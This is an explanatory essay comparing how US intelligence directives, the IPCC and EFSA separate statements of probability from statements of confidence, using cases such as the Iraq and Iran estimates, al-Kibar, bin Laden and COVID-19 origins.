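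The estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq "possesses proscribed chemical and biological weapons and missiles", yet it also said that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. A definition of high confidence might not have prevented the error, but readers could have asked how the evidence met it.

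The box had other problems that a definition alone would not have solved. According to *Explaining Uncertainties*, part of a Senate committee's 2004 review of the estimate, only one nuclear judgement appeared under "moderate". The judgement was that Iraq had no nuclear weapon but was "likely" to have one by 2007 to 2009. A single confidence level therefore covered both a claim about the present and a forecast, although the evidence for the two could easily have differed in strength.

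The council listed questions under "low" confidence, such as whether Saddam Hussein would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda if he became desperate. The box didn't answer these questions, so readers couldn't tell whether the agencies thought he was unlikely to share the weapons or had no idea.

The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, disagreed with the other agencies about Iraq's nuclear programme and explained its doubts without using a label. It said that Iraq might be making a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons, but that the evidence was inadequate to support that judgement. INR was therefore questioning the strength of the case, without claiming to know that Iraq had no such programme.

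### How the two judgements came to need two sentences

After the Iraq estimate and the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act required reviews of whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The first version of Directive 203, issued in June 2007, required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain its basis.

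That version didn't define the levels either, so agencies wrote their own guidance. Most of them adopted the council's three levels. ODNI reports that they all put the most weight on the quality of the sources, but only some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that someone was deceiving them. One agency could therefore have assigned "high" confidence to a judgement based on one trusted source inside a secretive government, while another assigned the same judgement "moderate" confidence.

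Senior readers complained that they couldn't follow the result. In June 2013 Robert Cardillo, the deputy director of national intelligence responsible for integrating the agencies' work, issued guidance on the difference. It described probability as the chance that an event will occur, and confidence as the analyst's degree of conviction, based mainly on trust in the sources. It required the council's reports and the President's Daily Brief to give the two in separate statements. Other offices could still decide whether to use confidence levels.

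Cardillo promised to extend the separation to all the agencies, and the January 2015 version of the directive did so. It also shifted the definition's emphasis from conviction to the analyst's confidence in "the basis" for a judgement. Conviction is close to the feeling of being sure, which Wheaton distinguished from analytic confidence. But the same paragraph of the directive also refers to confidence in the judgement itself, so it isn't quite clear what an analyst should rate.

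Arguments continued after the new rule. Agencies were still revising their guidance in December 2018, and the internal history questioned whether confidence levels were worth keeping.

The two amendments since then have dealt with other matters. One strengthened the role of the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure. (It is dated January 2022, probably by mistake, because it cites a memo from that August.) The other requires annual training in the standards. The directive appears to be still in force in October 2026. ODNI's list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included it this year, and the Federation of American Scientists' list of the same name shows no replacement. Congress may yet intervene, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that reached the Senate calendar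 in May, has a section on analytic standards.

### A worked example: Iran in 2007

The 2007 Iran estimate is useful because its authors had a box explaining the difference between likelihood and confidence, but did not yet have to put them in separate sentences. Here are seven of its judgements, with the words that carry each kind of uncertainty:

| Judgement | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
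| Iran halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. | none given | high |
| It had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. | none given | moderate |
| It has imported some fissile material that is usable in weapons. | "probably" | low |
| It will be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by late 2009. | "very unlikely" | moderate |
| It will be able to do so at some time in 2010–2015. | "probably" | moderate |
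| It would use secret sites to make the uranium. | "probably" | moderate |
| It has obtained a nuclear weapon from abroad, or will. | "cannot rule out" | none given |

The estimate's first two judgements give a confidence level where a reader would expect odds. Friedman and Zeckhauser asked whether "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its programme meant a 20% or a 60% chance that it had. The estimate doesn't make this clear. They counted 19 places where the estimate used "confidence" to convey probability.

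They also claimed, wrongly, that none of its judgements gave both a probability and a confidence level. Four in the table do, each in a single sentence. The 2015 directive would forbid all four, because it bans giving both in the same sentence. It would not forbid the first two judgements in the table, which give only a confidence level, though it generally advises explaining the likelihood as well.

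The sentence about imported material is easy to split in two: "Iran has probably imported at least some weapons-usable fissile material. We have low confidence in this judgement because ..." The analysts would then have to give the reason for their low confidence. Under the council's definition, it could be that they distrusted a source or had only fragments of information, and an official might want to respond differently to each.

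The judgement about late 2009 is harder to split. In the original sentence, the analysts judge "with moderate confidence" that this is the earliest possible date, and add that it is very unlikely. The first claim is about how fast Iran's engineers could go if everything went well, and the second is about how well things would actually go. The analysts might have known more about one than the other, and they could have said so by using two sentences for each claim.

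According to the box, "cannot rule out" in this estimate refers to an unlikely or remote event that deserves a mention because of its consequences. The IPCC, by contrast, declined to give any probability when it wrote that a sea level rise of 2 metres "cannot be ruled out". Anyone who learned the phrase from one of these documents could misread it in the other.

When the agencies disagreed, the council usually reported the disagreement instead of lowering everyone's confidence. All of them had high confidence that the 2003 halt lasted at least several years, but the Department of Energy and the council itself had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole weapons programme. Only INR thought Iran was unlikely to be able to make enough uranium for a weapon before 2013.

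Most of this detail had little effect on the public debate. CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a later case study, reports that the uproar over the opening clause about the halt "drowned out" the more nuanced findings. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work. Iran was still openly enriching uranium, which can also lead to a bomb. The high confidence applied to a narrower claim than many people understood, and a better confidence scale would not have changed that.

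### The directive and the IPCC compared

| | US directive | IPCC guidance |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Even odds | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Probability bands | Separate, meeting at their edges | Mostly overlapping |
| Levels of confidence | None defined; the council uses three | Five, from very low to very high |
| Basis for confidence | Logic, sources and the analyst's knowledge of the topic | Evidence and agreement |
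| Disagreement among experts | Analysts report significant differences | Lowers confidence |
| Usual presentation | Both judgements, in separate sentences | Often only one of them |

A 60% chance is "likely" to an American analyst but only "more likely than not" to the IPCC. The American term is more informative because it sets an upper limit as well as a lower one. The IPCC's "likely" suits a team that can show that the chance is at least two in three but can't say how much higher.

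British intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick" with gaps between its seven bands. For example, "likely" covers roughly 55–75% and "highly likely" starts at about 80%. They can also separately rate their confidence in an assessment as high, moderate or low.

Intelligence analysts also have to give odds on weak evidence more often than IPCC teams do, because they have less freedom to describe the evidence and leave out the odds. Kent wrote that officials told that something was impossible to estimate would ask, "what are you paid for, anyway?", and the present directive tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. Unlike in an IPCC report, "likely" on its own implies nothing about the evidence, so readers depend on the second sentence, which states the analysts' confidence.

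## Can the two judgements really be separated?

National Intelligence University researchers raised a more basic objection to confidence levels than poor definitions in an internal history that ODNI released in 2024. Using information up to April 2019, they argued that the factors that matter for a probability matter just as much for the confidence in it. Good sources and sound reasoning make an analyst surer both that something will happen and of the estimate itself, so the two judgements may give a reader the same information.

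They gave an example with two imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow and add that confidence in this judgement is moderate. But they called it "nonsensical" to write that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade and then report low confidence. It's hard to see how anyone could be almost certain of an invasion based on evidence they barely trust.

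The researchers also noticed that most intelligence products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. A label that appears on nearly everything isn't very useful. They asked their colleagues whether the agencies should reinforce the confidence levels, refine them, replace them or do nothing.

In their 2012 paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser suggested why analysts merge the two judgements. An analyst who thinks that every question has a right answer, and that the job is to find it, will naturally treat "probably right" and "well supported" as the same thing. Judging analysts by their "batting average", the share of their predictions that prove correct, makes this worse. An analyst who thinks a dictator has a 60% chance of surviving the year will be right most often by predicting flatly that he will survive.

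### Where the objection holds

The researchers' reaction to the Sylvania example has a basis in arithmetic. An analyst who is unsure of the right estimate and has several candidate figures in mind should report their average, weighted by how plausible each one is. If that average is 50%, the analyst may still be very unsure, because the right figure might just as easily be 10% as 90%.

If an average is 95%, at most a tenth of the weight can go to figures of 50% or less, because even if all the other figures were 100%, the average would be only 95%. An analyst with serious doubts about the evidence will therefore usually have to lower the estimate from "almost certainly" to "probably", and the probability will then already reflect those doubts.

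At 50%, as with the two coins, the probability can't reflect doubts in this way, so a separate statement of confidence is most informative there.

### Extreme odds on thin evidence

But an estimate can also be extreme from the start. In 2012 Friedman and Zeckhauser thought analysts would have very little confidence in the odds that any given candidate would succeed Bashar al-Assad as Syria's leader. If there were 25 plausible candidates and no reason to favour any of them, each would have a 4% chance. Analysts following the US directive could then say that each man would "almost certainly" not be the successor, but they would have to state low confidence because they knew nothing about him. One good report from inside the palace might raise one candidate's chance from 4% to 60%.

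The Sylvania example sounds absurd partly because an invasion on any particular day is so rare. If a country in Sylvania's position invades on one day in a thousand, an analyst needs evidence about 19,000 times as probable before an invasion as on an ordinary day to reach 95%, and a rumour can't provide that. The opposite claim seems sensible, though it pairs the same two phrases: "Sylvania will almost certainly not invade tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgement, because we have no sources in its army."

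A similar case arose at the White House in 2007, when Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush about al-Kibar, a site where Syria was reportedly building a nuclear reactor. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe the briefing in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, using Hayden's own account. Hayden was sure that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme ("Of course it is"), but his analysts couldn't find the rest of the programme, so he could offer the judgement only "with low confidence". Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and decided not to strike.

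The al-Kibar example is weaker evidence than it looks. Friedman and Zeckhauser present it as a case of near certainty without reliable evidence, yet they later say that the evidence there was more reliable than the evidence about Osama bin Laden's hiding place. Perhaps the analysts had good grounds for saying the site was military but poor grounds for the separate claim that it was part of a weapons programme. Hayden may also have been reporting how sure he felt, when the failure to find the other parts of a programme should have lowered his odds. But Bush clearly learned something from "low confidence" that he would not have learned from "almost certainly".

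The 4% estimate for the Syrian candidate rests on almost no evidence, but it probably won't change much. New information has at most a one in fifteen chance of raising it to 60%, because the current estimate should equal the average of the possible later ones, and a fifteenth of 60% is already 4%. Analysts should therefore have low confidence in the figure if they are rating the evidence behind it, but high confidence if they are rating its stability.

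### What confidence might consist of

Friedman and Zeckhauser deal with this difficulty by dividing confidence into components. One is the reliability of available evidence, meaning how far an estimate rests on facts about the case rather than on what the analyst assumed beforehand. A doctor can tell a patient that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease simply because few people have it. After a full set of tests, the doctor might tell her the same thing based on much more reliable evidence about her.

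They call another component the range of reasonable opinion, which is how far apart the defensible estimates lie. This range often narrows as the evidence improves, but not always. Climate scientists can run detailed simulations and still get quite different results from different models. Conversely, someone with very strong prior beliefs may see only one reasonable answer without any evidence for it.

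The remaining component is responsiveness to new information, or how much analysts expect the estimate to change if they keep working on it. This depends on practical matters such as time, money and access, as well as on the evidence. For example, an estimate is more responsive if a spy could settle the question next week than if nobody can settle it before the decision is due.

These components matter to decision-makers for different reasons. Unreliable evidence may make it unfair to act even when the odds favour acting. Courts tell juries to disregard hearsay, and many people object when police single someone out because of the group he belongs to. Bush faced a similar problem with al-Kibar, since he would have had to justify an attack with evidence about Syria, not just a strong suspicion.

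A wide range of opinion gives a leader reason to ask why people disagree, but an average hides the disagreement. When President Obama asked for the odds that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60%. Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials had had a run of successes and trusted their methods, whereas his work on Iraq's weapons had left him wary of circumstantial evidence.

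Responsiveness matters most for deciding when to act. Obama first heard about the compound in autumn 2010 and told officials to look for other ways of finding out who lived there. By the following spring they had exhausted the practical options, and the occupants might notice the surveillance or leave. The evidence was still circumstantial and his advisers disagreed, but waiting had stopped being useful, so he ordered the raid. Waiting made more sense at al-Kibar, because analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon.

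Friedman and Zeckhauser also explain why counting sources, which some agencies' definitions of confidence encourage, is a mistake. Several sources are usually better than one, but a single decisive source can be enough for a sound judgement, just as one credible eyewitness can be enough for a conviction.

The researchers who objected are right that reliable evidence affects both the probability and the confidence. But someone who knows that an estimate is 60% still doesn't know whether another month's work would change it.

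The division also exposes a problem with the usual labels. For example, the evidence on whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030 is largely speculative, and reasonable people differ widely about how likely it is, which suggests low confidence. But further study is unlikely to change anyone's estimate much in the time available, which suggests high confidence. An analyst who must choose one label could defend either, or settle on "moderate", and the reader would not know why.

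### Confidence in a range

The range of reasonable opinion may also offer a more mathematical way to connect the two judgements. Jebeile and Drouet (2014), in *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC*, argued that confidence and likelihood come from conflicting methods, which raises the question of whether using them together is rational. One pair of IPCC findings shows how a conflict can arise.

In its 2013 assessment, the IPCC said with high confidence that climate sensitivity was *likely* between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and with medium confidence that it was *very unlikely* to be above 6°C. "Likely" means at least 66%, so the first finding implies at most a 34% chance of any value outside its range, including those above 6°C. The IPCC therefore seems to have had high confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C was no more than about a third, and medium confidence that it was no more than a tenth.

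If confidence applies to a topic, such as "sensitivity above 6°C", it can't be both high and medium. The conflict disappears if confidence applies to a claim about a probability. The scientists could have had excellent grounds for saying the probability was no more than a third, but only fairly good grounds for saying it was no more than a tenth.

On this account, assessors can raise their confidence without more research by giving a wider range of probabilities. Each range sits inside the next, and the widest has the highest confidence. An analyst could have low confidence that the chance of a Sylvanian invasion is above 95%, moderate confidence that it is above 80% and high confidence that it is above 55%. The analyst could then coherently say "almost certainly, with low confidence", although "likely, with high confidence" would probably be more useful.

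Assessors can separate the two judgements, but they can't set them independently. The evidence determines how much confidence a given range deserves, so assessors who need more confidence must give a wider range. The IPCC's rules make this trade-off hard to see, because a team is supposed to decide how confident it is in a finding before it considers the probability.

Some decision theorists add that higher stakes call for more confidence. Suppose a company has a new cleaning spray that might be dangerous. It could try the spray in one town, where holding it back would cost £10,000 and releasing it would cost £100,000 if it proved dangerous. Or it could launch nationally, where those costs would be £10 million and £100 million. In either case, releasing the spray has the lower expected cost if the chance of danger is below 10%.

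The company's safety team gives a best estimate of 8% and two ranges:

| Confidence | Probability that the spray is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Medium | 5–9% |
| High | 2–15% |

The company might accept medium confidence for the trial in one town. Every figure in the medium-confidence range is below 10%, so it goes ahead. It wants high confidence for the national launch, and that wider range includes figures on both sides of 10%, so the company needs a rule for deciding. If it judges by the worst figure, the expected loss is £15 million from launching and £10 million from holding back, so it holds back.

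The ranges also help catch mistakes. If the team had given 6–8% as its high-confidence range and 5–9% as its medium-confidence range, it would have contradicted itself. But the method doesn't define "high" confidence, so another team might look at the same evidence and give 1–25%. It also doesn't specify how much confidence a £100 million decision requires, so somebody has to choose, and that choice can determine whether the spray goes on sale.

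### The case for a single probability

Bayesian decision theorists treat a probability as a degree of belief, which people should revise as evidence arrives. A strict Bayesian would reject the company's reasoning about the national launch. Multiplying both costs by a thousand leaves the break-even point at 10%, so if £100 million is exactly a thousand times as bad for the company as £100,000, the decision should stay the same. (It might not be, if the larger loss would bankrupt the company. But then the company should include bankruptcy in the costs instead of changing the range of probabilities.)

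The objection to Ellsberg's rule applies here too, because the 8% already allows for the bad cases and judging by 15% counts them twice. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, most decision theorists regard a dislike of ambiguous odds as misguided. A single probability is enough for an immediate choice between releasing the spray and holding it back.

It isn't enough for deciding whether to run a test. Suppose the company also makes a kettle, and the kettle and the spray each have an 8% chance of being dangerous. In either case, releasing a dangerous product costs the company 100 and holding one back costs it 10. With no further information, the company should release both, at an expected loss of 8 each.

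The company has already studied the kettle thoroughly, and no available test could change the estimate. The spray contains a new ingredient that a laboratory could check. Four times in five, the result would lower the estimate to 2%, and one time in five it would raise it to 32%. These results average out at 8%, as they should:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 32% = 8%

After the good result, the company would release the spray, with an expected loss of 2. After the bad one it would hold the spray back and lose 10, which is much better than the expected loss of 32 from releasing it. The expected loss with testing is therefore

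0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6

The test cuts the expected loss from 8 to 3.6, so the test is worth up to 4.4. Testing the kettle is worth nothing. The company should treat the two products differently, even though the probability of danger and the costs are the same.

The calculation uses only ordinary probabilities, but a reader who is given only the 8% figure can't do it without also knowing what a test might find and how probable each result is.

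The words "low confidence" wouldn't be enough either. The company needs to know whether new information could push the estimate past 10%, and a "low confidence" rating is at best a hint that it could. If the test could move the estimate only to 7% or 9%, the company would release the spray whatever the result, so the test would be useless however uncertain the estimate was.

The single-probability view therefore accounts well for responsiveness, provided that assessors report how their estimate might change as well as the estimate itself. It is a less adequate response to people who think a government should have reliable evidence before it bombs a reactor or imprisons someone. They are asking what justifies harming someone, and a more accurate estimate of expected loss would not answer that.

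### The food authority's version

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the European Union agency that advises on food risks, has adopted something close to the single-probability view. It asks its scientists to combine as many sources of uncertainty as they can into an overall statement of probability. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) explains why. It followed a year in which every EFSA panel tried out a draft of the guidance.

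One of their reasons is that officials often have to compare numbers. Suppose scientists estimate that people consume 10 units of a chemical and that 20 units would be safe. If the scientists describe the uncertainty only as "moderate", an official has to guess whether the true intake might exceed the safe dose, as the engineer did with the sea wall.

Words can also hide disagreement among scientists, as "a serious possibility" did among Kent's colleagues. Phrases such as "low uncertainty" or "no concern" suggest that the risk is acceptable, which is for officials to decide. Benford and colleagues add that people are bad at combining several probabilities in their heads, so it is safer to put numbers on the important uncertainties and calculate the result.

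The European Food Safety Authority doesn't think ratings of evidence and agreement can replace a probability, because they don't give the range of possible answers or the chance of each. It would use scales like the IPCC's as a working step, to help its scientists settle on a probability.

Benford and colleagues tell scientists who doubt their own probability to widen it into a range, such as "5–15%" instead of "8%", though they acknowledge that traditional Bayesians use only precise probabilities. In effect, the width of the range replaces the confidence rating. EFSA's scientists report one of the nested ranges, the Russian dolls described earlier, without saying which one it is.

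The guidance sets out the limits of this approach. Scientists can give a probability only for a well-defined question, roughly one whose answer could settle a bet. People could bet on the score of a football match, but not on whether it will be "a good game". If scientists can't include some source of uncertainty in the probability, they must describe it in words alongside, and the probability then depends on an assumption about what they left out. If they have no evidence, they should not give a probability or draw a conclusion.

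EFSA has kept the policy. Its online tutorial, *Uncertainty Analysis Guidance*, tells assessors to always try to express the uncertainty in their conclusions as a probability.

The kettle and spray examples are a good reply to EFSA, because "8%" describes both. A range may not distinguish them either, since "5–15%" could come from large studies that conflict or from a cautious guess. Likewise, the IPCC gave a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity in 1990, 1995, 2001 and again in 2013, so anyone who compared only those ranges might think scientists had learned nothing in 23 years.

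EFSA has a partial answer. Benford and colleagues also want scientists to describe the main causes of uncertainty, partly so that officials can decide whether to pay for more research. An official reading about the spray would learn that nobody had tested the new ingredient, which is more useful than "low confidence". But this description is still a second judgement alongside the probability. EFSA has dropped the confidence grade, but it still asks for an explanation much like the one the US directive expects after a confidence level.

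Scientists at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) have to judge the strength of the evidence before they give any probability, because they must decide whether they have enough to give one. The IPCC is stricter and normally requires high confidence before a team states a likelihood. EFSA requires only some relevant evidence, so an official who receives a probability from its scientists can assume much less about the evidence behind it.

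## Do assessors use the scales consistently?

A reader can compare two findings marked "medium confidence" only if the teams behind them mean roughly the same thing by that term. IPCC authors increasingly choose the same scale, but they disagree about what it measures. Researchers know much less about intelligence analysts, whose reports are mostly secret.

### Confidence has taken over

Mach and colleagues (2017) counted the calibrated terms in the summaries of the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments. They found that the number of terms had grown, that authors increasingly preferred confidence to the other scales, and that statements of low certainty had become rarer in the Summaries for Policymakers.

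*Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) extended the count to three special reports from 2018 and 2019. Confidence terms made up 79% of the calibrated language in the summary of the report on 1.5°C of warming, 94% in the land report's summary, and 98.5% in the summary of the report on the ocean and ice. Ratings of evidence and agreement had almost vanished from the summaries, though authors still used them in the chapters.

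The balance between confidence and likelihood terms depends partly on who is writing. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) counted 1,979 confidence terms and 1,212 likelihood terms in the physical science volume of the fifth assessment. The counts were nearly equal in that volume's Summary for Policymakers, at 136 and 120. In the 1.5°C report, 71% of the likelihood terms came from a single chapter, whose team included 42% of the report's physical scientists.

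Some of this is reasonable, because physical scientists work with models that produce probabilities, whereas an author who studies ways to cut emissions told Janzwood that evidence on matters such as social impacts is often not numerical. But a reader who finds no likelihood in a chapter can't easily tell whether the subject didn't allow for one or the team preferred the confidence scale.

These totals don't show how often one finding carries both ratings, because the researchers counted terms, not pairs of terms.

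Authors also filter what reaches the summaries. Low ratings were fairly common in the chapters of the special report on the ocean and ice but nearly disappeared from its summary. Authors explained that space was short and that governments might ask why they were being told about things the scientists didn't know. A minister who reads only the summary therefore sees mostly the better-supported findings, and could conclude that the whole subject is better understood than it is.

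The filter may be weaker among physical scientists. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues found that average confidence was about the same, a little above "medium", in the chapters and summaries of the fifth assessment's physical science volume. They called this tone "remarkably conservative", given how widely scientists agree that people are changing the climate. But the average doesn't quite show that, because IPCC authors can state their best-supported findings as plain facts with no rating, which leaves those findings out of the average. A team that moves on from settled questions to harder ones will also write "medium" more often without becoming more cautious.

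### What authors think the words mean

Janzwood also interviewed 14 people, including authors from four chapters of the land and ocean reports and some of the officials who train and support them. Nearly all thought the system was reasonably effective, but they disagreed about how its parts fit together.

Most interviewees treated the grid of evidence and agreement as a conversion table, in which both "medium evidence, medium agreement" and "limited evidence, high agreement" become "medium confidence". Two thought confidence added something to those ratings. One said that rating the evidence and agreement only commented on the literature, whereas stating confidence meant "owning" the assessment.

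If the cod team had robust evidence but only medium agreement, an author of the first kind would look for the nearest box on the grid, while one of the second kind might ask whether they would stand by the claim if it turned out wrong. The two could easily choose different confidence levels. Janzwood objected that rating evidence is a personal judgement too, since somebody has to decide how much research is enough.

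Authors also disagreed about how confidence relates to likelihood. Some treat the scales as two ways of saying the same thing, and write "very likely" when they have numbers and "very high confidence" when they don't. Others think likelihood is only for reporting what a model or statistical study found, and confidence is for giving their own verdict on the finding. Most interviewees leaned towards the second view, but one clearly held the first.

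The IPCC states that Arctic sea ice "very likely" decreased in every month of the year between 1979 and 2018. On the first view, this means the authors are at least 90% sure that it did. On the second, it means an analysis produced a probability of at least 90%, and the authors still have to say whether they believe that figure.

Interviewees also disagreed about whether readers could assume that a likelihood rests on high confidence. Some wanted to print both ratings, but one thought this would confuse authors and readers. A team projecting the future of glaciers had data it could analyse statistically, but it reported "medium confidence" instead of a likelihood because it thought the models were too simple. One of its members admitted that they had not done this consistently and weren't sure whether they should.

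Kause and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors from several disciplines. Physical scientists knew the guidance better than the others did and followed it more often. Authors' confidence rose more with the strength of the evidence than with the level of agreement, although the guidance doesn't rank one above the other.

The survey also asked authors what range of probabilities they thought a likelihood term covered. They gave wider ranges when the term came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence". Officially, "likely" means 66–100% in both cases. Widening the range is a sensible response to weaker evidence, but it means the confidence rating changes how even experts read the likelihood term.

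Some of the inconsistency has practical causes. Most authors do IPCC work on top of their usual jobs, often at night and at weekends. Some teams write the text first and add the ratings once they know which findings will go into the summary. Authors also sometimes use the scale's words in their everyday sense. The land report said that large shifts in land use "will likely be necessary" to sustain the growth of food production, but "likely" was apparently not meant as a probability.

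Only two of Janzwood's interviewees had worked on a physical science report, so the interviews provide little evidence about the authors who use likelihood most. The disagreements still matter to anyone who treats the printed levels as data. *ClimateX* (2023), for example, is a collection of sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment that researchers use to test whether language models can tell how confident the experts were, with the printed level as the right answer. But if another team could reasonably have chosen a different level, a model that picks a different level may not have misjudged the evidence.

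### One word from two kinds of statistics

Authors who agree on what "likely" is for may still calculate it in different ways. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) traced several of the IPCC's likelihoods to the studies behind them. Some came from classical statistics, which is also used to calculate a poll's margin of error. Others came from Bayesian statistics, in which a 90% interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value, given the data and the researchers' prior assumptions.

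The IPCC sometimes combines the two. For its 2021 report, it used three studies of how much people had warmed the planet by 2010–2019:

| Estimate | Warming caused by people (°C) | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| First study (Bayesian) | 0.89–1.17 | 90% |
| Second study (classical) | 0.92–1.30 | 90% |
| Third study | 0.94–1.22 | 90% |
| IPCC | 0.8–1.3 | "likely" (at least 66%) |

The IPCC took the narrowest range, in tenths of a degree, that contained all three studies' ranges. Its range is wider than any of theirs, yet the IPCC gave it a lower probability. This is a reasonable way to allow for errors that the studies may share, but it includes doubt about the methods in the likelihood, whereas the glacier team included it in the confidence level. A reader comparing the two findings couldn't tell this from their wording.

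Dethier concluded that an IPCC likelihood means only that a claim reached a certain score on the best available method of comparing it with the evidence. Scientists can use such scores to compare studies that used different methods, but the scores are less useful to somebody building a sea wall, who needs to know the chance that water will come over it.

### A repeatable way to set confidence

Researchers have proposed several fixes. Janzwood wanted each chapter team to write down at the start how it would turn evidence and agreement into a confidence rating, and then to publish those rules. Mach and colleagues proposed replacing the confidence scale with five descriptions of scientific understanding: limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust. A minister reading a summary could at least have learned from "divergent" that the experts disagreed, which "medium confidence" does not show.

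Miersch and colleagues complain that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement that nobody else could replicate. They propose that authors start from systematic reviews when rating confidence, so that a second team could follow the same steps and see where the rating came from.

To judge whether carbon taxes reduce emissions, a chapter's team might currently read the studies it knows, discuss them and settle on "high confidence". In a systematic review, the team would follow rules set in advance. If another team reached only "medium", the two could compare their steps and find where they differed, perhaps because one had included studies without a proper comparison group.

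The proposal covers only quantitative research on what policies did after governments adopted them. It is meant for the groups that report on adaptation and on cutting emissions. It would not help the cod team decide how far to trust an ocean model's forecast for 2050, and it offers only interim steps where no systematic review exists yet. People still have to decide what counts as a good study and how many good studies justify "high", but the proposal lets others see and challenge those decisions.

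### Intelligence analysts and "moderate"

The internal history that ODNI released gives no figures for the apparent default to "moderate" confidence. The pattern might be harmless, because analysts seldom have perfect sources and may not often write about subjects on which they have almost no information, so "moderate" could usually be the honest answer. Analysts might also choose it as the safe option if they expect criticism for sounding either too sure or too doubtful.

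A simple experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers would ask analysts in different agencies to choose a level for the same file, each working alone, then repeat this with files whose evidence was plainly stronger or weaker. If the labels barely changed, analysts would be choosing "moderate" out of habit.

The nearest published experiment, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, instead tested whether people can consistently grade reports against the standards in Directive 203. ODNI's evaluators do this with a rating scale. The researchers used a simplified version with eight criteria, including how well a report expresses and explains uncertainty.

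The graders were postgraduate students in London, not intelligence staff, and the reports were answers to invented reasoning problems. In the first experiment, 41 students graded 27 reports after about half an hour with the scale. Agreement was poor, at 0.29 on a measure where 1 is perfect consistency. Agreement was zero under a second scoring system, which gave more weight to evidence and reasoning.

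In the second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes practising in groups of two or three. Agreement rose to 0.61, or 0.49 under the second scoring system. The correlation between the students' scores and those of more experienced graders also rose, from 0.29 to 0.61.

The gain may be smaller than it looks, though Marcoci and colleagues were cautiously optimistic about it. For the second experiment they picked the 13 reports on which graders had agreed least in the first. Some of that disagreement was probably due to chance, so agreement might have risen without any training. Students who had practised together also graded the same report. If one group was stricter than the rest, all its members would have given their report low marks, and this would have raised measured agreement about the report. The sample was also small, and the 95% interval around 0.61 ran from about −0.10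 to 0.89, which is consistent with anything from almost no agreement to a great deal.

Practice seemed to help the students agree on whether a report expressed uncertainty properly. They still disagreed about how well reports described their sources and whether the logic was sound, both of which should help determine an analyst's confidence. The researchers warned that training made a negligible difference to the reliability of a person grading alone, so they recommended using teams. ODNI already has two people evaluate each report separately and then discuss it, before a third checks the result.

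### The origins of COVID-19

In 2021 President Biden asked the intelligence agencies how the COVID-19 pandemic had begun. ODNI published a summary of their answers that August, *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*:

| Who | Most likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural exposure to an infected animal | Low |
| One agency, later identified as the FBI | An incident connected with a laboratory | Moderate |
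| Three agencies | No judgement either way | None given |

Without the confidence levels, the table would look like a vote of five to one for an animal origin. The levels show that the larger group thought its own case was weak, and that the FBI thought it had a somewhat better one.

The difference between the first row and the third is less clear. Analysts who lean towards one answer on poor evidence can report a judgement with low confidence or decline to give one. The agencies didn't all use the same threshold for this choice, and Directive 203 sets no minimum level of confidence.

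The summary also combined confidence and likelihood in single sentences, which the directive had banned six years earlier. In one, the five bodies "assess with low confidence" that natural exposure "most likely" caused the first infection. In another, most agencies judged, also with low confidence, that the virus "probably" had not been genetically engineered.

Elsewhere, the summary mentioned a lack of samples and full data from the earliest cases, but the reader had to connect those gaps to the low confidence.

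The Department of Energy moved from the undecided group to the laboratory explanation in 2023, reportedly with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA joined it, assessing "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was "more likely" than a natural one. Confidence and likelihood thus appeared again in the same sentence. The CIA added that both explanations remained plausible, which many people who saw only the headline about a laboratory leak may have missed.

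### Russia and the 2016 election

In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections*. One of its judgements was that President Putin and his government had "aspired" to help Donald Trump's chances of winning when they could. The report stated that all three agencies agreed with this judgement and, in a separate sentence, that the CIA and FBI had high confidence in it and the NSA had moderate confidence.

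The assessment followed the rule against combining confidence and likelihood in one sentence, partly because it gave no probability. Readers had only the confidence levels, as with the 2007 judgement that Iran had halted its weapons programme. They couldn't tell whether the NSA thought the claim less probable than the other agencies did or only trusted the sources less.

In 2020 the bipartisan Senate Intelligence Committee judged that the agencies had been justified in giving different confidence levels and had represented them properly. The CIA reached a different view in *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference*, an internal review published in July 2025. Its director, John Ratcliffe, a Trump appointee, had ordered the review.

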